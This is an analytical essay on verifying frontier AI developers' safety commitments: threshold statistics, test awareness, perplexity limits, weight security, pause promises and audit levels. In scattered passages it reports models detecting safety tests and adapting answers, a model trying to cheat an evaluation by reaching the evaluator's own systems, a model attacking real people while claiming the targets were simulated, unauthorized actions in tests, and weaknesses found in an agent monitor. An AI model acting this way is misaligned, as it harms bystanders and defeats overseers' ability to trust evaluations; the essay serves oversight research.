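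Adding tasks narrows the interval, but slowly. An interval of plus or minus 2.5 points needs about 1,540 tasks, which is a lot if experts have to write each one. Running the same 100 tasks fifteen times would give a better estimate of how the model does on those tasks, but they might still be easier or harder than the class of tasks as a whole.

The commitment therefore has to specify whose result counts in such a case. The teams could pool their results if they ran the test the same way. Here that gives 101 out of 200, or 50.5%, with an interval of about 44–57%. The model crosses the threshold by half a point, but the interval extends well below the threshold, so the crossing is uncertain.

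Another rule is to use the higher score, which makes sense because testers can easily fail to draw out an ability that a model has. But this is unfair to the developer if outsiders can repeat the test as often as they like. Suppose the model's true success rate is 45%. A single test on 100 new tasks would give a score of 50 or more about 18% of the time, and at least one of ten such tests would do so about 87% of the time. The commitment would therefore have to set the number of tests in advance.

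A better rule is probably to require the safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 50%. To avoid them, the developer would need a score of 40 or less with 100 tasks, but only a score below about 47.5% with 1,540 tasks. Developers would therefore have a reason to use more tasks if they wanted to avoid unnecessary safeguards. This is a numerical version of the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. In the example, the developer's own score of 45 would have triggered the safeguards before the outsider ran any tests.

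### Is the science too young?

Developers can object that all this assumes better tests than anyone has. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In the figures cheema cites, this suspicion affected a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring models in use could make up for some of this, but that is getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to track what they do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,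 the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. This is a serious problem when a developer relies on a low score to rule out a danger. It matters much less when the score is high, because suspecting a test doesn't enable a model to break into a hardened system. Evaluators still have to check that the model solved the task without cheating. UK AISI describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. An outsider who wants to confirm a score should therefore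 ask for the transcripts too.

Bad behaviour also remains informative when the model thinks nothing is at stake. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one made through software the victims rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models and recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

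Test awareness mainly weakens reassuring results. Developers could measure this effect, for example by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publishing the difference. If the difference is large, a commitment shouldn't treat a reassuring result as proof that the model is below the threshold.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Dangerous-capability tests have the same problem, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows.

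An exhausted benchmark can't rank the strongest models, but it can still show that a model has passed a commitment's 50% threshold and that the safeguards are due. It is less useful when a developer wants to show that a model is still below some higher threshold and has no test hard enough. For such cases, a commitment can name a score, such as 80%, at which the developer must either introduce a harder test or assume that the model has crossed the higher threshold too.

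Leakage is harder to deal with because keeping tasks private, so that they stay out of later models' training data, also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, as with OpenAI's private variant of ExploitBench. The developer could give the tasks only to the checker, or let the checker write new ones from published instructions. New tasks might be harder or easier than the old ones, so both teams should run an older model on both sets. If the older model scores the same on both, a difference in the new model's scores probably doesn't come from the tasks.

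The tests still have weaknesses despite these replies, and a developer could fairly refuse to promise that a single benchmark will settle a question for years. But those weaknesses are a poor reason to withhold the method, since scores from unreliable tests most need independent checking.

### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about a measure that avoids many of these difficulties. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>,

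perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. Developers measure it on the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

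On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the measure in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal has a measure but lacks most of the other parts of a checkable commitment.

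Perplexity suits independent checking because computing it requires only a model and a text, without special prompts, tools, graders or human volunteers. But outsiders can't currently confirm OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and that log-perplexity on that sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that scores from different companies aren't comparable, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently.

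Both problems look solvable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They worry more about cheating. Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want its model to look like a bad predictor. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to find a subtler one.

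The bigger problem is that perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score for what a finished model can do.

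| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. An auditor could have confirmed that every developer was complying while capabilities rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argues that a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

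It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability scores at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35–75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues would still accept such a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because they think a partial slowdown is better than none and that developers could add to the limit later.

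According to Faisal, Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. These measures are closer to the danger, but they bring back the problems of elicitation, worn-out benchmarks and models that may recognize a test. Kaplan observes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Crossing a perplexity limit could therefore trigger the more expensive tests automatically, but developers would also have to run them on models that stayed within the limit.

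## Checking safeguards, security and promises to pause

Unlike capability tests, many checks of a framework concern events that happened once or systems that change every week. To check who could have copied a model's weights in March, for example, someone has to inspect the systems, sample the logs and read records staff made at the time.

Testing alone can miss a lapse like one at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, contractors' chats went unfiltered until April 2026. An outside team could have attacked the public product throughout those eleven months and found the classifiers working normally.

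Random sampling might have missed the gap too. If one chat in a thousand bypasses a filter, an auditor has to draw about 3,000 chats at random for a 95% chance of finding one that did. It is quicker to list every route to the model, such as the app, contractors' accounts and staff tools, and check a few chats from each, because if the filter is off for a whole route, any chat from that route will show it.

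### What a claim of robustness should state

Outsiders learn little from a developer's claim that its safeguards are robust unless the developer also states who attacked them and when, how hard the attackers tried, and how often they succeeded. The contractor chats suggest that the developer should also state what share of use the safeguards cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of who might attack the safeguards on models that could help create new biological weapons: a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It recommends that such attackers be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models", but doesn't specify how many hours of attempts this covers or what failure rate would be too high.

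For weapons that already exist, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier version of its filters. An outsider could check that only if someone had kept a copy of the old classifiers and ran the same attacks against both the old and new versions.

Outside testers can begin with ordinary accounts. Some of them should then learn how the safeguards work, because real attackers may find out, and safeguards that withstand a well-informed tester are more likely to be sound. The testers can also check whether the developer's monitoring detected them. Once the developer has fixed the weaknesses, they try again. Their report should include the hours spent without success, since three successful attacks in ten hours is a much worse result than three in a thousand.

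The date matters because attackers keep finding new methods and developers keep fixing weaknesses. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described retraining its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks and adjusting the model's instructions when it had no immediate fix. An auditor could sample past jailbreak reports, check how long each weakness remained unfixed, and try the old attacks again.

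### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards. The research institute RAND grades protection against theft from SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker it should stop. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for SL3, which should stop "most malicious attackers", before a company develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. SL4 should also withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states.

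Auditors can't stage a real attack by a hostile state, so they have to check individual controls and hire people to try to break in. A security certificate is weaker evidence than these tests. ISO 27001, for example, is a standard for managing information security that requires a company to identify its security risks and manage them systematically. A company could meet the standard and still have its model weights stolen by a determined state.

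Whether a company passes a security audit can depend on which attackers its standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to biological weapons. Two auditors who inspected the same controls, one using the old text and the other the new, could have reached opposite conclusions.

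Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the controls it planned in 2024. These include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and using fake weights as bait for intruders. Revealing that such bait exists probably does little harm, but it would be useless if intruders knew which files were fake. So a developer can publish the security level it claims, the attackers it excludes, the date of the last outside test and the number of serious weaknesses still open, and show the rest to an inspector.

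An inspector could then choose twenty occasions when someone accessed the weights and ask to see the approval for each. Anthropic also cuts off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reported in September. An inspector could test that by trying to send out a harmless file.

### Records of what a company did

Checking promises about conduct requires other evidence. The table covers four of Anthropic's promises, a monitoring rule at OpenAI that Fortune described, and a general promise to pause.

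| Promise | Record that would show it | What the record could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months (Anthropic) | The published reports | Very little |
| Get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks (Anthropic) | Dated minutes and the version of the report that members received | Whether the case did rely heavily on rivals |
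| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks (Anthropic) | The determination and the emails before it | Concerns that nobody wrote down |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into greater capabilities (Anthropic) | The date training ended and a log of the model's first uses | Capabilities research under another name |
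| Alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and pause it automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time (OpenAI) | Time stamps for alerts and pauses | Activity that the monitors didn't detect |
| Pause training | Job logs from every cluster, with power and billing records | Computing that the company didn't declare |

Anyone can check parts of the first promise by comparing dates. Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic published the August report on August 14, exactly 30 days after the period it covered ended on July 15. It had introduced this allowance on July 8, a week before the period ended, saying that thorough reports are hard to finish if they must include very recent events.

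Under the third promise, the company decides when the time limit for publishing begins. If staff raise a concern in March and the company makes its determination in June, it can publish in July and still be on time. An inspector would therefore need to see the earlier discussion as well as the final memo.

OpenAI's monitoring rule is a good model for a pause clause because it has a trigger, a time limit and a consequence that doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to impose it. An auditor could test it by planting a harmless imitation of an escape attempt and checking whether the pause followed. OpenAI's broader promise would be harder to check. Sam Altman described it in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) as a promise to "take action if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, and no log could show what the company's leaders felt.

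Promises to pause are difficult to check. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", though Anthropic was describing rival companies in several countries trying to check on one another. An inspector allowed into one company's own data centres has an easier job, but still has to find out whether the company rents others.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

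Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the necessary safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

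Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It moved SL4 security into the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

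The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and its public texts give no sign that a pause was due when it dropped its promise to pause, so it probably didn't breach the wording. But people had valued the promise because it was unconditional, and a promise to stop is of little use if the company can withdraw it when stopping starts to look expensive.

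Its replacement is much harder to check. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If one careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether it is in either situation, and an outsider would have even less.

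Anthropic's argument about competitors supports a conditional promise to pause, but it doesn't require conditions that nobody can observe. The company could have promised to pause unless a rival had publicly released a model above a stated score on a stated test. That promise would be weaker than the 2023 one but just as easy to check.

Events in the autumn showed how unclear the new triggers are. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross that threshold if AI has doubled the pace of progress. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,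 found no separate announcement. Both statements can be true, but they leave outsiders unsure whether Anthropic thinks it will soon have a highly capable model, and so whether its promise to delay could already apply.

Anthropic has nonetheless paused more since it dropped the promise. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped training on some higher-risk tasks for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in tests. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The delay was a precaution and no incident had prompted it, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei expects smaller-scale research, which is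 continuing, to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote cited in Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

An outsider can't confirm even the length of that delay, because Anthropic had never published a start date. To show that it lost six weeks, Anthropic would have to provide a training plan written before the decision. It would also have to define when the delay ends, since for now it lasts until the company is satisfied with its progress.

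### What the Risk Reports and outside reviews added

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. They have been more candid than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who also reported the anger over version 3.0, began as a sceptic but now thinks the reports contain a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming, including the contractor chats.

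The outside reviews recorded some disagreements. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by July 15. Anthropic had estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR worked out from the private version of the report that the factor was about 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

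The public could not have worked this out, and can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. Even with these limits, a reader learns more from a named reviewer who disagrees in public than from the developer's report alone.

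### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to show

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, but the current version still has a clause halting development at the Critical threshold, the kind of clause that Anthropic dropped. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the supporting documents. A capability report assesses whether the model has reached a threshold, and a safeguards report matches each route to severe harm with the controls against it and estimates the remaining risk.

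Google DeepMind's process starts earlier, when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company then assesses how close the model is to a dangerous level and plans its response. Once the model reaches that level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

An inspector could check that each document existed before the decision it was supposed to inform, but both companies allow someone, such as OpenAI's leadership, to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. A pause is easier to check under OpenAI's text, which specifies a definite consequence, but Google DeepMind's makes preparation easier to check because a plan is due before the danger arrives. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model, with redactions, while Google DeepMind reserves some information about unresolved public dangers for governments and other organizations.

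### When a precise promise turns out to be wrong

Developers object that a precise promise, written before the facts are known, may require the wrong thing. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and argued that the extra time had made them better. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. By then it thought the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

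The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define, and Anthropic writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0 described it as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant faster progress or more productive researchers, so version 3.1 specified faster progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons.

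But precise wording also let Anthropic recognize the lapse in 2024. If it had promised to test "regularly", nobody could have called a three-day delay a breach. Less reassuringly, Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests to six months.

One reply to the objection is that a developer can keep both precision and flexibility by dating each version and logging every change with the reasons for it. Anthropic's log mostly supports this for small changes. A reader can see when the rule on insiders changed, what it was before and why it changed. xAI and Google DeepMind offered less than this when they weakened parts of their frameworks.

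The log is least helpful on the biggest change, version 3.0. Its entry describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but readers could follow a table listing each old promise as kept, weakened or dropped.

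A more serious problem is that Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A developer with that freedom could delete the promise just before reaching a threshold and still log the change accurately. The log would show what the promise was on a given date, but that doesn't make the promise safe to rely on. The developer would also have to give advance notice of changes and make none once the promise has come into force.

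### A pause that an outsider could check

Anthropic's 2023 wording, a temporary pause if scaling outruns safety procedures, is a useful starting point. It has a consequence, but it leaves open when the pause starts, what stops and when work may resume. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, filled some of these gaps by having developers pause certain work when a model fails a set of evaluations, notify other developers, and resume only at stated safety thresholds. In The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic itself called for rules on what would trigger and lift an industry-wide pause, and who would oversee it. A single company could write:

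> We will give every new model our published hacking test before it finishes training. We will stop all training jobs on more than 1,000 chips within 48 hours unless the result shows with 95% confidence that the model solves fewer than half the tasks. Jobs that train the same model count as one job. Work on safeguards may continue below that limit. Training may resume when an evaluator we have named in advance confirms in writing that our safeguards have passed the published safeguard test. We will announce the pause within a week. The evaluator may read the job logs, power records and bills for every data centre we own or rent. We may change this promise with 90 days' notice and published reasons, but not during a pause. If the promise proves mistaken during a pause, the evaluator may waive it and must publish the reason.

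Suppose the test result arrives at 10 a.m. on March 3, and the logs show that the last large job stopped at 6 p.m. on March 4. The company has met its deadline with 16 hours to spare. If the company then runs a 4,000-chip training job on March 9 without a waiver or the evaluator's confirmation, it has broken its promise, whatever the job was for. Two people with the same logs should agree on both points.

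The waiver answers most of the objection that the commitment is too rigid. If the test turns out to be badly designed, the company can still get out of the pause, but it has to convince someone else and explain its reasons publicly. The company can also adjust the 1,000-chip limit as chips get faster, provided it does so in advance.

The wording has weaknesses. The evaluator could be too close to the company. The company could hide a data centre, although it would have to keep large power bills out of the records, and it could also do much useful research on 1,000 chips. A company worried about its rivals might refuse to sign without an exception for competition, which it could write to refer to a rival's published test score. The hardest part may be writing the safeguard test. If nobody knows how to write a good one, the company could pause for a very long time or resume after passing a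 test that proves little.

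## Choosing who checks and what they may see

An evaluator checking that promise to pause would read job logs, power records and bills, which companies rarely publish. A patent describes an invention for anyone to read, but a developer that described its safeguards as openly would help attackers. Most serious checks therefore need someone who can see more than the public can, and the public must decide how far to trust that person.

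### The case for secrecy

Developers withhold some details because they would help attackers, and others because they would help rivals. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November 2026 assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The two kinds need different treatment because instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous indefinitely, while a training technique loses most of its commercial value once rivals have caught up. A developer could therefore publish the technique after a year or two. Readers can't tell from a redacted passage whether the developer removed it for safety, to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

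The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret on national security grounds. Examiners still read the full application, but the patent office can't grant a patent until the government lifts the order. An AI developer with a secret safety case is better off, because it gets credit for its commitment immediately.

The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, but a poor reason to let nobody look. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers, under strict terms. (Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.)

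Letting reviewers in carries some risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about twelve a year across all the companies studied, so the risk from one review is probably small, but the theft of a model can't be undone. Homewood and colleagues suggest logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and vetting reviewers like new employees.

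### Four possible checkers

Members of the public can do more than they might expect. Anyone can compare versions of a framework, check when a report came out or try to jailbreak a released model. But they can't see models that a company uses only internally, and they can easily mistake the product in front of them for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error and describe four forms of it:

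- The checker tests the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together.
- The company protects its customer accounts well but its model weights badly.

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats were an example of the first.

Vetted researchers can find out the worst a model could do, but they need more than an ordinary account. Useful access includes versions without safeguards, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and sometimes its weights. Researchers tend to fail because they have too little time and because the developer can withdraw their access. Brundage and colleagues also list everyday obstacles, such as providers that update a model during a test or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. Special access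 can also spoil a test. To test whether a company notices someone spreading a harmful project over several accounts, a researcher has to look like any other customer. That may mean breaking the terms of service, so the researcher needs a promise that the company won't sue.

A paid auditor with access to logs, minutes and interviews can check what a company did as well as what its models do. The main weakness is that the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. Enron, for example, paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing a lot of income if it upset Enron, and it sometimes had to audit arrangements it had helped to design.

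Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can see classified intelligence about attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has much less. Tests by the two institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But governments seldom publish much about their tests, and they struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A government may also want a dangerous capability for itself, which could make it a poor judge of how much the public should know.

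The best choice of checker therefore depends on the promise. Researchers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but checking a promise to pause requires an auditor with access to the records. For questions about biological weapons, a government institute is probably the safest choice.

### What outside reviewers have seen so far

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outsiders usually saw little before a model's release. Even the most extensive access they knew of consisted of testing through the API that customers use, some private documents, chains of thought, versions of the model without safeguards, one staff interview and the company's assurances on specific points. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

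METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments have gone further. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team and sample data from its tests. The report concerned harmful actions that a model might take on its own. METR interviewed staff and had Anthropic complete a checklist of the most important assumptions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report.

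For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged each removal reasonable on balance, but thought part of one passage could have been published with little harm. METR also reported two facts from private correspondence. One of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and an automated scan for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Neither changed METR's conclusion, but readers of Anthropic's report would not have learned about them.

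Another review, METR (2026), found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's reassuring conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed with it based only on the evidence Anthropic presented.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

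METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models was one of the deepest so far. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding around fifteen interviews and examining data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

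Deeper access did not help the public judge for itself. In the March review, the redacted material had little effect on METR's conclusions, but in November Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its judgement.

A reviewer can also warn readers about a misleading summary without revealing the underlying material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

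### Four levels of assurance

A developer that promises an "external audit" could mean almost any of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose a specific definition, under which an auditor of frontier AI uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

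| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some documents; the company's written assurances | Whether the system has glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
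| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; any decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Whether the company has made large undeclared training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; the chips themselves; sites inspected at short notice by several independent teams | Whether the company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

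Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic matched an AAL-2 audit in length and in its use of interviews, but covered only one question. The check that Anthropic dropped concerned computing records, which AAL-2 calls for.

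The levels help with the "stated access" part of the proposed standard. If a company promised to stop all training jobs above 1,000 chips, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to accept its word that it had stopped. An AAL-2 auditor could read a sample of the logs and would probably notice carelessness. Only an AAL-3 auditor could expect to find a large training run that the company was hiding. A developer that offers an AAL-1 audit of its pause can therefore call the pause "independently audited" while promising very little checking.

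Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse when those change. This would prevent a company from citing last year's audit for this year's model, but an expensive audit could then last only a few weeks.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so some of them would gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the levels wrong, and the paper acknowledges that the upper two aren't yet feasible. But other people should probably test whether an AAL-2 audit finds enough to justify its million-dollar cost.

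### Does the company follow its own framework?

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower check, a compliance review, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. They leave the question of whether the framework is any good to a separate adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

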